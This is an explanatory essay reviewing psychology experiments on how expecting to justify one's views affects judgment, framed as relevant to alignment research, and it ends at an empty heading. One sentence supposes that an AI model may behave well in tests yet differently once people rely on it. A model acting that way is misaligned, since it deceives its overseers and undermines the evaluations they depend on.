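# How accountability affects the quality of judgment, and what this suggests about alignment researchers

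## What is accountability, and how do psychologists test its effects?

In the psychology of judgment, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to other people. Psychologists have studied its effects on thinking since at least the 1970s, mostly in laboratory experiments in which some participants expect to explain themselves and others do not. The experiments only partly support the everyday assumption that people think better when they know they will have to justify their thinking. Depending on who is asking and when, people may look for flaws in their own view, shift towards the view of the person they are about to face, or defend their existing view more firmly. These findings matter for any work in which people must defend judgments that nobody can readily check, including alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their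 developers and users intend.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers break accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences for doing well or badly. Suppose an analyst has to estimate whether a country is building nuclear weapons. The audience (the person or group to whom the analyst owes a justification) may be a colleague or a boss, and the analyst may or may not know what that person already thinks. A boss may want to see sound reasoning (process accountability) or a forecast that came true (outcome accountability). Some bosses tolerate dissent and some don't, and their reactions to a mistake can be mild or severe. Changing any one of these conditions may change how the analyst thinks, or only what the analyst says. A finding about accountability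 is therefore nearly always about one particular combination of conditions. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this research, told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that accountability is not a single variable, so it is not very surprising that it has many different effects.

Tetlock argued for studying the effects of accountability on judgment in a 1985 chapter, *Accountability: The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice*. Research on judgment at that time relied on laboratory experiments with isolated individuals, and Tetlock argued that it had virtually ignored the social and organisational settings in which people actually make decisions. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the chapter, Tetlock wanted to complement the usual picture of the person as information processor with a picture of the person as politician. This second picture assumes that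 people everywhere have to account for their conduct, and that they generally want to keep the approval and respect of those to whom they account. The chapter reported no new experiments and drew instead on published ones and on case histories of policy decisions.

Fourteen years later, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research at length in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked four questions. How do different ground rules for accountability affect people's thoughts, feelings and actions? When does accountability weaken a bias, make no difference, or make the bias worse? Does it change how people think, or only what they say they think? And what are accountable people trying to achieve? The second question has the most obvious practical interest, and the review is best known for its list of the conditions under which accountability helps. The third is the hardest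 to test, because someone who has changed their mind and someone who is being polite can give the same answer on a questionnaire. The literature has kept growing since. For a systematic review, Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) screened 6,559 records and included 211 studies, containing 266 experiments, from the years up to 2016.

### The standard experiment

Most of the classic studies share one basic design, which Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) describe in full in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people for their views on four political issues of the day: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. Participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts and feelings on an issue, and they also rated each policy on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair,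 foolish to wise, bad to good).

The experimenters promised one group complete confidentiality. To make the promise believable, they had these participants write a five-digit number of their own choosing on each page instead of a name. They also told the participants that nobody at the university would analyse their answers, because the researchers would send the pages to another institution.

The experimenters told the other participants that they would later have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in an audiotaped conversation. These participants also signed their names. Some knew nothing about their future partner, some heard that the partner was a consistent liberal, and some heard that the partner was a consistent conservative. Half the participants wrote out their thoughts before committing to ratings, and half did so afterwards. The experimenters assigned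 people to groups at random, so a difference between the groups should come from the instructions rather than from the people in them.

The researchers took all the measurements before any conversation, so the experiment tests the effect of expecting to justify oneself, not the effect of arguing with somebody. The accountable participants, like everyone else, were told that their written thoughts would stay confidential; only their ratings would go to the discussion partner. This helps the researchers distinguish changes in what people think from changes in what they say. If only the ratings move towards the partner's politics, the participants may just be getting along, but if the private notes change too, their thinking has probably changed.

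Expecting the conversation made accountable participants more nervous. They rated their nervousness at 4.30 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.11 for the confidential group. Oddly, they also liked the experiment more (4.16 against 3.37) and said they were having more fun. Still, this accountability is mild, because the audience is a fellow participant whom they will meet once and who has no say over their grades, salary or next grant. Of the parts of accountability that Tetlock and Mellers list, the design captures "to whom" and "for what" fairly well but almost entirely leaves out "with what consequences".

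### Being watched, being paid, and caring

The two groups in this design differ in more than whether they must justify their judgments. The accountable participants have also given their names, expect to be tape-recorded, and are about to meet a stranger. Being watched may be enough to produce the effects.

For at least one kind of judgment, being identifiable may matter more than having to give reasons. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) had 150 students write a short essay on whether the United States should explore Saturn and then grade their own work on an eleven-step scale. One group expected to defend their grades under their own names to an accomplished doctoral student. A second group expected to defend theirs in writing to the same reader, but anonymously. The third group was promised confidentiality and did not have to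 defend their grades. Students graded themselves lower when the reader could tie the grades to them. The named group averaged 7.21, the anonymous group 7.94 and the confidential group 8.27. The gap between the last two was small enough to be chance, so having to give reasons had little effect on its own.

The result is less clear than it looks, because many students were wrong about whether they would have to justify their grades. Of the students in the anonymous group who answered a check question, only 28 out of 49 believed that they would have to, compared with 40 out of 45 in the named group. In the confidential group, who did not have to justify their grades, 16 out of 44 believed that they would. The finding survived a statistical adjustment for these beliefs, but it is hard to separate being accountable from being identifiable in an experiment when participants keep confusing the two.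 Sedikides and colleagues suspect that in ordinary usage, holding someone accountable already implies knowing who they are.

A general self-consciousness about being watched cannot fully explain the effects of accountability, though. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the tape recorder was the same for all of their accountable groups, yet the groups reacted quite differently depending on what they knew about the partner and whether they had already committed themselves.

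Having to justify a view affects judgment differently from having to pass it on. In an older line of experiments, expecting to describe something to an uninformed listener made people more prone to overattribution, the habit of reading a person's conduct as a sign of character while overlooking the pressures of the situation. Accountability made people less prone to it, probably because the listener in an accountability experiment may know as much as the speaker and can object.

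Researchers also often fail to separate accountability from payment for accuracy. Participants who are paid for right answers have a reason to be accurate, but they don't have to justify their answers to anyone. Vieider (2011) observed in *Separating real incentives and accountability* that experiments on real incentives often also lead participants to expect that they will have to justify their choices, so nobody can tell whether the money or the accountability caused the effect. When Vieider separated the two, accountability reduced the number of people who reversed their preference because the same choice was worded differently, while money had no effect on these reversals.

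Finally, accountability differs from caring about the result, since people can care a great deal about a decision without having to answer to anybody for it. The two seem to have opposite effects at least some of the time. Tetlock and colleagues cite a study by Tetlock and Kim (1987), *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, in which raising the importance of the task made people more overconfident and accountability made them less so. This gives some reason to doubt the argument that a group of researchers needs no outside scrutiny because its members care so much about the problem.

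### Measuring the quality of judgment

To say that accountability improves judgment, a researcher needs some way to tell good judgment from bad, and the literature uses at least four.

Accuracy is the simplest measure of judgment quality, and it requires a task with a known answer. Tetlock and Kim showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 more. The researchers could then check the predictions against the actual answers.

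Psychologists can use the same task to measure calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is 70% sure of each of a hundred predictions should get about seventy right. Calibration and accuracy often improve together, but one can improve without the other. In *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, Ruscio tested 112 people on the kind of predictions clinicians make, and found that accountability improved their confidence judgments under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy.

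A third approach is to test whether accountability reduces a bias that psychologists have already documented. The experimenter varies something that should make no difference to people's judgments, such as the order in which the evidence arrives, and checks whether it does. People show a primacy effect, for example, if they give early evidence more weight just because it came early. The experimenter then tests whether accountable people show less of this effect. This method is useful because it works even when nobody knows the right answer to the particular case.

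Many of the findings depend on the last measure, integrative complexity, which scores the structure of a piece of writing from 1 to 7. The score combines differentiation, which is the number of distinct sides of a question that the writer recognises, and integration, which is how far the writer connects those sides. Integration requires differentiation, since a writer who sees only one side has nothing to connect.

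Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the scale with participants' answers about capital punishment. One participant, whose answer scored 1, condemned the death penalty as barbaric, said the wickedness of the crime was irrelevant, and wondered why some people found this so hard to grasp. Another, whose answer scored 3, was torn because some crimes seemed to call for death but courts make mistakes and might execute an innocent person. This participant saw two considerations but did not connect them. A third, whose answer scored 5, first explained that people disagree because some take the victim's point of view and others the criminal's, then supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes and only where guilt was beyond doubt. This participant combined the two considerations into a rule. A score of 7 would require a grasp of complicated trade-offs between values, and nobody in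 the study received one.

Two trained scorers read the answers, one of whom knew neither the hypotheses nor which group an answer came from. Their scores correlated at 0.87, so the scale is reasonably reliable, and where they differed the researchers used the blind scorer's number. The scale itself doesn't favor a political position, since one can argue for or against the death penalty at any level of it. But the scores were low, with group averages between 1.32 and 2.05. When a researcher reports that accountability made people "more complex", the typical answer has moved from seeing one side of the question to showing some awareness that there is another. The participants' politics also affected the scores. Most participants were liberal, and conservative thoughts, unlike liberal ones, tended to raise the score because they appeared as qualifications in otherwise liberal answers.

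The larger problem is that a complex answer need not be correct. Scorers look only at structure, so a writer can earn a 5 by carefully connecting irrelevant considerations. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, showed how this happens. They asked students to predict the grades of a student called Robert from a useful fact, the number of hours he studied each week. Some participants also got useless facts, such as that Robert was cheerful, or that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. One participant took the dating history as a sign of emotional instability and hence of poor grades. Another decided that cheerfulness meant superficiality. Among the participants who had the useless facts, those who wrote more complex descriptions of Robert made predictions closer to the average (a correlation of −0.46), as though the irrelevant details had weakened the effect of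 the relevant one. Robert was fictional, so there was no true grade to compare with, but it is a logical mistake to let worthless evidence weaken good evidence. When the extra facts were relevant, the more complex thinkers if anything made predictions further from the average, as they should have. Whether it helps to consider many things therefore depends on whether they are relevant.

To measure accuracy, calibration or a known bias, the experimenter must know the right answer, or at least which features of the case should make no difference. Scorers can rate integrative complexity without knowing either, but the rating doesn't show whether the judgment is right. Outside the laboratory, often nobody knows the answer, and even afterwards the record can mislead. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of an analyst who correctly warns of an event, which leads the government to prevent it, so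 the record shows a false alarm.

This difficulty is severe in alignment research. Much of the research concerns AI systems more capable than any that exist yet, and a method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. A model that behaves well in a test may also behave differently once people rely on it. A researcher can therefore work for years without a clear sign of whether the work has made anything safer. Funders and colleagues can't wait that long, so they ask the researcher to justify the work before anyone can check its results, by giving a theory of impact, an explicit account of how the research is supposed to reduce the risks from AI.

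## What do people do when they expect to justify their views?

In his social contingency model, Tetlock assumes that people want the approval of those they answer to, with as little mental work as possible. How they think therefore depends on the easiest way to stay acceptable in their situation. In the model, this depends mostly on whether they know what their audience thinks and whether they have already committed themselves to a position.

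Suppose the intelligence analyst who has to estimate whether a country is building nuclear weapons has heard her boss say in several meetings that it is, and she hasn't written anything yet. The easiest thing she can do is agree. She can skip weighing satellite photographs against defectors' stories, because she already has an answer that her boss will like. Tetlock calls this rule of thumb the acceptability heuristic. It produces conformity, because she moves her stated view towards the one her audience holds. Conforming to one audience can make a person less accommodating to everyone else. Tetlock and colleagues cite research showing that negotiators who expect to justify a deal to the group they represent have more trouble reaching a compromise than negotiators without that pressure, probably because their group wants them to be tough.

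If the boss has kept quiet, the analyst doesn't know what opinion to agree with, and anything she writes may draw an objection. Her best protection is preemptive self-criticism, which means thinking of the objections herself before she commits to an estimate. In the model, this is close to a last resort. People examine their own views when they can't take the easier option of agreeing with their audience, and scrutiny alone doesn't make them conscientious.

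Finally, suppose she sent off her estimate last month and a committee now wants her to defend it. Adopting the committee's view or looking for flaws in her own would make her look weak, and Tetlock and colleagues assume that people don't want to seem to lack the courage of their convictions. She will therefore spend most of her effort finding reasons why she was right, which is called defensive bolstering.

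People can mix these responses. Somebody who doesn't know an audience's opinion may guess at it, lean that way, and also prepare for objections. None of these responses is good or bad in itself. Interviewed for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock pointed out that a politician who moves towards the public's view may be a coward or may be responding to the will of the people. A politician who refuses to change position may be rigid or principled, and one who sees both sides may strike people as thoughtful or as a flip-flopper. An analyst who adopts her boss's view will be right when the boss is right, but the boss learns nothing from her agreement.

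### Testing the model

The model grew partly out of an experiment in Tetlock's 1983 paper *Accountability and Complexity of Thought*. Some participants expected to justify their views to a person whom they knew to be liberal or conservative. According to Psych Safety's summary of Tetlock's 1985 chapter, these participants shifted their stated positions towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Participants who knew nothing about the person's views didn't shift, but they scored higher on integrative complexity, which measures how many sides of a question a writer recognises and connects.

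The 1985 chapter also pointed to a practical scheme that fits this result, the political scientist Alexander George's "multiple advocacy". People from different parts of an organisation debate a decision in a structured way, while the top leaders keep their own views to themselves. If the model is right, the leaders' silence is essential, because once they show a preference, participants can gain acceptance more easily by agreeing with it than by arguing well.

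In their 1989 experiment on four political issues, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger also varied prior commitment. Half the participants rated the policies before writing down their thoughts, and the other half rated them afterwards. Participants in each half had one of four audiences (nobody, a partner with unknown views, a liberal or a conservative), which made eight groups of roughly 40 people each.

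Two details of the design affect how to read the results. Participants with a liberal or conservative partner knew where that partner stood on each of the four issues. The liberal, for instance, supported affirmative action and the nuclear freeze and opposed capital punishment and tuition fees. Everyone also learned about their audience before writing or rating anything, so the people who rated first could have adjusted their ratings to suit the partner. Their "commitment" was also slight, since it consisted of marks they had just made on a form that the partner would see.

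These were the average scores. Complexity and attitude ratings both run from 1 to 7, and a higher attitude rating means a more liberal position.

| Whom participants expected to face | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Partner with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
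| Liberal partner | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative partner | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote first, those with an unknown partner scored 2.05 for complexity, compared with 1.56 for those who answered to nobody. The reported test implies a gap of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The group with an unknown partner also scored clearly higher than people who expected a liberal or a conservative. Its advantage over the unaccountable group was statistically significant on three of the four issues. On the fourth, tuition fees, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

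Among people who had already rated the policies, an unknown partner had the opposite effect. Their complexity was 1.39, compared with 1.64 for people who had rated first and answered to nobody. It was even lower with a liberal partner, at 1.32, but the drop with a conservative partner, to 1.47, was only just significant. Expecting to talk to an unknown partner therefore raised complexity by half a point if people had not yet rated the policies, and lowered it by a quarter of a point if they had. Only the timing of the ratings differed, and this is the best evidence in the experiment for treating self-criticism and bolstering as separate responses.

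The people who wrote first conformed to their audience's views. Those who expected a liberal averaged 5.49 on the attitude scales, those who expected a conservative averaged 4.37, and the unaccountable group averaged 4.80. The shift to the left was larger than the shift to the right. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the liberal mood among the students made them less willing to move towards a conservative.

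The researchers also measured how one-sided each set of notes was by dividing the number of liberal or conservative thoughts, whichever was larger, by the total number of thoughts. A score of 1 meant that every thought pointed the same way. When people wrote first, the notes of those with an unknown partner were more mixed (0.75) than the notes of those who answered to nobody (0.82). But the notes of people who expected a conservative were just as mixed (0.74). The model doesn't really account for this, because those people knew their audience's views and shouldn't have needed to consider both sides. The reason is probably that most of the students were liberals, so preparing to meet a conservative added unfamiliar arguments to the ones they already believed. Notes written for the liberal partner were as one-sided as notes written for nobody, which suggests that an audience with known views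 may broaden people's thinking somewhat, but only if it disagrees with them.

People with an unknown partner could also have moved towards the middle of the scale to avoid giving much offence. Tetlock and colleagues considered this possibility before they ran the experiment. The group's average rating was 4.68, only slightly closer to the midpoint of 4 than the unaccountable group's 4.80. This is weak evidence against such a shift, because if liberals and conservatives both moved towards the middle, their movements would partly cancel out in the average. The rise in complexity is better evidence that these people were doing more than avoiding offence.

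Research on persuasion is mixed on the same point. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments in which people learned that somebody was about to argue against their views. Across 20 studies, people moved towards the other side by an average of 0.37 standard deviations before hearing any argument. In three studies, including Tetlock's 1983 experiment, people knew the topic but not the position they would hear, and they showed no reliable movement (0.11, with a margin of error from −0.25 to 0.46). People apparently need to know a position before they can conform to it, as the model assumes. But an earlier review by Johnson and Eagly, which Wood and Quinn cite, covered five studies in which people expected to state their views to others whose positions they didn't know, and concluded that they became more moderate. Some people probably do respond to an unknown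 audience by moderating their views.

### Where the predictions failed

Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to conform to a known audience's views whether or not they had time to think, because a rule of thumb should work quickly, almost automatically. But when people gave their ratings before writing about the issue, the audience made no significant difference. Those who expected a conservative averaged 4.67, those who expected a liberal averaged 4.71, and the unaccountable group averaged 4.64. People conformed only when they had first spent several minutes writing about the issue.

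This fits poorly with a theory based on mental laziness, because the supposedly lazy response took some effort. Tetlock and colleagues had also described an alternative before they saw the data. People who expect to talk to a conservative may try to imagine how a conservative sees the issue. This brings conservative arguments to mind, which then carry more weight when people decide what they think. Conformity would then take time because it comes from trying to understand someone else. The researchers concluded that the shifts in their experiment mostly happened this way.

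If they are right, "take some time to think about it" is poor advice for someone who already knows what the boss wants to hear, and who may spend the extra time coming to see the matter as the boss does. That could improve the judgment when the boss knows something relevant, but it doesn't protect against conformity. However, the conclusion rests on one experiment with mild social pressure, and people may conform much faster when their job depends on it.

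Committing to a view by rating a policy simplified people's thinking only when they also expected to defend themselves. Tetlock and colleagues had also not predicted this. They expected people who rated a policy first to have simpler and more one-sided thoughts afterwards, even if nobody would ever question them. This followed from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict with something they have done, and ease the discomfort by finding justifications. But among people who weren't accountable, those who rated first had slightly more complex thoughts (1.64) than those who wrote first (1.56).

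The counts of liberal and conservative thoughts complicate this result. Unaccountable people listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue if they had rated first, compared with 1.75 if they hadn't. Since the group was mostly liberal, this looks like people collecting support for views they had just stated. The paper reports no separate test of this comparison, so the difference may be partly chance. Still, private commitment may encourage people to collect supporting thoughts even though it doesn't stop them from recognising another side. The drop in complexity among accountable people is also clearer than the change in how one-sided their notes were. Among those who had rated first, accountability made the notes significantly more one-sided only when the partner was a liberal (0.92 against 0.86).

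People can also be committed to a view they haven't stated publicly. Wood and Quinn found that when a topic was involving and had immediate consequences for people, those warned that somebody would challenge their view strengthened their own case and resisted. They moved towards the other side mainly on topics that mattered less to them. The participants expected to hear an argument, not give one, so the comparison with accountability is indirect. But the finding suggests that strong personal stakes can have much the same effect as a prior public statement, and that participants in laboratory studies may conform partly because they don't care very much about the topic.

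Personality explained less than Tetlock and colleagues had hoped. More dogmatic people wrote somewhat simpler thoughts overall, but they weren't especially likely to bolster a position or especially unlikely to criticise one. Socially anxious people didn't conform more than others, though the researchers had expected them to. They did write more complex thoughts than others when they hadn't committed themselves and didn't know their partner's views, and simpler ones when they had already committed themselves and expected a conservative partner. So anxiety seems to have strengthened whichever response the situation produced. Each of these correlations comes from a group of only about 40 people, and most of the other predictions about personality failed, so the correlations are best treated as leads for further research.

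In Tetlock's earlier work, people who kept to their own views when they knew their audience's views had thought in more complex ways than people who gave in. In 1989 this was true only of the more conservative students who expected a liberal partner. Liberals who kept to their views before meeting a conservative thought in no more complex ways than anyone else in their group. Tetlock and colleagues attributed the difference to the students' surroundings and saw no need to assume that liberals and conservatives think differently. A liberal at Berkeley who was about to meet one conservative still agreed with most of the campus. The audience that affects people's thinking may therefore be wider than the one person an experimenter tells them about.

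### Changed minds or changed statements?

When somebody tells a conservative partner that capital punishment is fairly sensible after all, they may have come to believe it or they may be avoiding an argument. The difference matters to an organisation whose analysts agree with their boss. A confidential survey could still recover the analysts' real opinions if they have only changed what they say, but if their private thinking has changed, they will sincerely repeat the boss's opinion in the survey too.

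The 1989 experiment offers some evidence, because participants' notes changed too, even though they believed the partner would see only their ratings. Among people who wrote first, those who expected a liberal listed 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 1.75 and 0.78 in the unaccountable group. Those who expected a conservative listed fewer liberal thoughts (1.49) and more conservative ones (0.93). These changes are small, about a quarter of a thought in each direction, but people had no obvious reason to flatter a partner in notes they thought were private.

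Tetlock and colleagues then tested whether the change in the notes could explain the change in the ratings. They compared the groups' ratings again, adjusting for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had written. This is roughly like taking two people with the same private notes but different partners and checking whether their ratings still differ. The ratings still differed, but by less, so only part of the conformity went along with a change in private thinking.

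The part of the shift left over after the adjustment may be tact. It may also reflect changes in thinking that a simple count misses, since the analysis counts a strong argument the same as a weak one. The part that the notes do explain is ambiguous as well. A participant who had already decided to side with the partner could have spent the writing time preparing what to say. The decision to conform would then have changed the notes, but in the analysis it would look as though new thoughts had changed the participant's opinion. Half the participants also wrote their notes after giving their ratings, so their notes can't have caused those ratings. The safest reading is that conformity affected people's private thinking to some degree, but the experiment can't establish how much.

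Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move to their audience's position and snap back when the audience disappears. The 1989 experiment couldn't detect these because the researchers took their measurements while everyone still expected the conversation. Evidence on how long shifts last comes from studies in which the experimenter warns people of an opposing argument and then cancels it.

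Wood and Quinn list several such studies, and three of them give the elastic band only modest support. In a 1973 experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, people who still expected to hear a peer argue against them stood 0.19 standard deviations closer to the other side than a comparison group. Those who learned that the argument was off stood 0.15 further away. This is the snap-back Tetlock describes, but each group had only about 35 people, and both figures are small enough to be chance. In a second experiment by Cialdini's group, from 1976, people had not moved on average (−0.02), so there was little to reverse. Hass and Mann, also in 1976, found a much larger initial shift of 1.01 when people expected an expert to make a persuasive case on a factual question. About half of that shift (0.49) remained after the cancellation, though with so few participants this figure is also very uncertain.

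Shifts towards an expert on a question of fact would plausibly last longer than shifts towards a peer on a matter of taste, because learning that an expert disagrees gives people some reason to change their minds whether or not the expert turns up. Such small studies can't confirm this.

Another sign of elasticity is that the early agreement seems to help the persuader little. Wood and Quinn found that people who were warned of an argument became more agreeable before hearing it, but once they heard it, they defended their own views and resisted more than they would have without the warning.

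People may sincerely hold a view that they later abandon. Tetlock told Beck that people sometimes shift deliberately, but at other times drift without noticing towards what they take to be the prevailing view. Wood and Quinn lean towards the explanation that people are partly protecting their self-image. Someone who expects to hear a persuasive speaker may avoid feeling gullible by agreeing in advance, as though they had thought so all along. They would report the new view honestly, even in private, and could still drop it a day later. The usual method of comparing public statements with confidential ones would therefore miss this temporary belief, though it can expose a deliberate performance.

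### When audiences disagree

In all these experiments, people faced one audience at a time. At work they often answer to several, and those audiences may want opposite things. When they do, conforming is no longer easy, because satisfying one audience means displeasing another.

In *Coping With Accountability Cross-Pressures* (2000), Green, Visser and Tetlock examined how people respond when their audiences conflict. People may do the harder thinking needed to satisfy both audiences, or they may evade the choice by passing the decision to someone else, putting it off, or leaving the situation. If the analyst's boss is sure that the country is building a bomb and the head of the neighbouring department is sure that it isn't, she can write an estimate that takes both views seriously. She can also refer the question to a technical panel, wait for next month's satellite pictures, or ask for a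 different assignment.

All three kinds of evasion fit the assumption that people look for the easiest way to stay acceptable. They can also be sensible, since the panel may know more than the analyst and next month's pictures may settle the matter. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether an analyst is waiting for evidence or for the problem to go away.

The same assumption implies that conflicting audiences should produce careful thought mainly where people can't easily escape the decision. Adding overseers may not help on its own. Tetlock told Beck that the checks and balances of the American government should in principle encourage more complex thinking, but that accountability to too many parties can end in "analysis paralysis". Many scholars of public administration blame accountability to multiple overseers for policy failures and badly run organisations, while others see advantages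 in it.

People may also withdraw when they face a single audience, if they don't accept its right to question them. Beck quotes Lerner and Tetlock's review as saying that decision makers who sense that an illegitimate audience wants to influence their beliefs may assert their views even more vigorously or disengage from the task.

The standard experiment can't show much about how people avoid having to justify their views, because it gives them few ways to do so. Participants in the 1989 study had to rate four policies and fill a page on each. They couldn't refer the question to a colleague or put off answering it.

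## When does expecting to give reasons improve judgment?

People who expect questions from an audience whose views they don't know tend to notice more sides of an issue, but this may not lead them to a better answer. The 1989 experiment on political attitudes couldn't test whether it does, since there is no correct rating of capital punishment. Tetlock and other psychologists therefore turned to tasks in which people tend to make a known mistake, and tested whether accountability reduced it.

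### Jumping to conclusions

One such mistake is holding on to a first impression. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock gave participants the evidence in a murder case and asked them to judge the defendant's guilt. Some read the incriminating evidence first, and others read the evidence in the defendant's favour first. Everyone eventually read the same evidence, so the order shouldn't have mattered.

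People who didn't expect to justify their judgment gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Tetlock and Boettger report that accountability eliminated this primacy effect and also improved people's memory of the evidence. But according to Psych Safety's summary of Tetlock's 1985 chapter, this happened only if people knew they would be held accountable before they saw the evidence. People who found out afterwards still relied on their first impressions.

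If the case file opens with a violent quarrel between the defendant and the victim, a reader will probably start to imagine how the defendant committed the crime. People who decide legal cases tend to fit conflicting evidence into one coherent story, and they reassess individual facts to suit the verdict they are leaning towards. When an alibi witness appears on the last page, the reader can keep the story by deciding that the witness is mistaken. A reader who expects to explain the verdict to somebody has a reason to take the witness more seriously, because the listener may well ask about the alibi.

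"Eliminated" means that Tetlock could no longer detect a difference between the groups, so a small primacy effect may have survived. Order can also distort judgment in the opposite way, when people overreact to each new fact and give too much weight to the last thing they read. Someone who fights a first impression too hard could make this mistake.

In a 1985 experiment by Tetlock, participants read an essay for or against affirmative action and judged what its writer really thought. Some were told that the writer had chosen a side freely, and others that the side had been assigned. An assigned essay is poor evidence of its writer's beliefs, but readers who did not expect to justify their impressions still tended to assume that the writer meant it, an error called overattribution. Readers who knew before reading that they would have to justify their impressions made more allowance for the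 assignment, but those who found out only afterward did no better than those who never had to.

It isn't obvious how much readers should allow for the fact that an essay was assigned. People may argue badly for a view they detest, so even an assigned essay could be a weak clue to what its writer believes. The accountable readers adjusted their judgments in the right direction, but the experiment can't show that they adjusted them by the right amount.

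### Overconfidence and flattering self-assessments

Neither experiment measured whether people's conclusions were true, since the murder case had no independently known verdict and the readers had only an essay to go on. Tetlock and Kim could measure accuracy because their participants predicted how real people had answered a personality questionnaire. Participants saw 16 of a person's answers and then predicted another 16. Some weren't accountable, some learned they were accountable before seeing the first 16 answers, and some learned it afterwards. Only those who knew beforehand predicted more accurately, and their confidence was also more realistic.

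Improving accuracy is harder than reducing overconfidence. Suppose a participant says she is 80% sure of each of her 16 predictions and gets 10 of them right, which is about 63%. She is overconfident by about 17 percentage points. She could remove nearly all of that by saying she was 65% sure, without making better predictions. To get 12 right instead of 10, she has to understand the test-taker better, perhaps by noticing that someone who enjoys parties also gave several answers that suggest they like solitude.

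Tetlock and Boettger attribute both improvements to the more complex impressions that accountable participants formed of the test-takers. This is plausible for a task in which people's answers don't all point the same way. However, Tetlock and Kim randomly assigned accountability, not complexity. Participants who wrote more complex descriptions may also have read the answers more carefully, which may have helped more than the complexity did.

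The evidence for a gain in accuracy is weaker than the evidence for a gain in calibration, since Ruscio found no gain in accuracy in clinical prediction. Ruscio did find that accuracy was related to need for cognition, a person's general taste for effortful thinking. A lasting habit of thinking hard may affect predictions in ways that brief social pressure doesn't. The two tasks also differ in many ways, and Ruscio found that performance depended markedly on how much clinical information people had.

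People are often overconfident about their own work as well as their predictions. Sedikides and colleagues ran four experiments on this. In the third, described earlier, being identifiable mattered more than having to give reasons. In the first, 77 students wrote a page on whether the United States should explore Mars and then graded their own essays for clarity, style, transitions, logic and persuasiveness. Before grading, 41 of them learned that they would have to defend the grades in a ten-minute conversation with a prize-winning doctoral student of logic and English composition. The other 36 expected their grades to stay confidential.

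On a scale from 1 (an F) to 9 (an A), the accountable students gave themselves 6.31 on average and the others 6.82. The gap is about 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. If accountability made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time, which is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so the later experiments matter more. The second ruled out two other explanations: that the accountable students had a specific reader in mind rather than a vague one, and that they were deferring to someone of high status. The fourth traced the effect to students' expectation that someone would evaluate them, which made them concentrate on their weaknesses. *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement* reports a follow-up experiment in which attention to one's weaknesses again explained the lower grades.

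Looking for weaknesses before somebody else finds them is close to what Tetlock means by preemptive self-criticism. But a lower grade isn't necessarily more accurate. Sedikides and colleagues compared accountable students with unaccountable students, not with an independent grader, so a student who wrote an excellent essay and modestly gave it a B would count as a success. They also acknowledge that they can't separate what students privately thought of their work from how they wanted to appear. Students may have been reluctant to tell a prize-winning writer that their own page on Mars deserved an A and then explain why.

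Psychologists other than Tetlock have reported improvements on different tasks. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 1983 study by Kruglanski and Freund in which accountable people paid more attention to evidence against their hypothesis. They also cite studies by Hagafors and Brehmer (1983) and Murphy (1994) in which accountable people became better at judging how one thing varies with another. The best evidence on timing, however, comes from Tetlock's own experiments.

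### Why people need to know in advance

In the murder-case, essay and personality experiments, the participants who learned too late that they would have to give reasons help to rule out the possibility that accountability simply makes people give safer answers. Someone who expects questions could choose a less extreme verdict, say that the essay writer's beliefs are hard to know, or claim to be only 65% sure of a prediction. These answers would look less biased even if the person's thinking had not improved.

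But if caution explained the results, people who learned about the accountability after seeing the evidence should have improved too, and they didn't. They could also have played safe, since they hadn't given their answers yet and expected to justify them just as much as the others did. The better memory for the murder evidence also suggests a difference in how people read it, because answering cautiously wouldn't help them remember more facts.

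The late warning may have failed because people had read carelessly and no longer remembered enough of the evidence when they finally had a reason to weigh it. Or they may have already formed an impression and used the remaining time to defend it. Letting people reread the file after the warning would help to separate these explanations. A second reading should mostly fix a memory problem, but people already attached to a verdict would probably reread the file in a way that favors that verdict.

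The 1989 experiment on political issues somewhat supports the second explanation. Its participants didn't have to remember any evidence, and they all knew their audience from the start. Those who had already rated the policies nevertheless wrote simpler thoughts when they were accountable. But they had marked their opinions on a form that the partner would see, whereas the late groups in the other experiments had made no public commitment. Both explanations may well be right, each for a different situation.

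In the essay-grading experiment, the students learned that they were accountable only after finishing their essays, when it was too late to improve them. They could still judge the essays honestly, because they had to defend the grades they gave themselves and not the essays. If they had been asked to argue that their essays were good, they would probably have looked for strengths. This suggests that people can assess finished work more critically if a reviewer asks them to justify their assessment rather than the work itself. Sedikides and colleagues didn't compare the two requests, so this remains a guess.

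An intelligence agency that wants its analysts to weigh the evidence on a nuclear programme evenly should therefore tell them about the review before they open the files. If it announces the review when the draft is ready, reviewers may still catch errors that the analysts missed, but the agency will have lost most of the benefit measured in these experiments, which came from participants' own thinking before they were questioned.

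### Which audiences prompt self-criticism?

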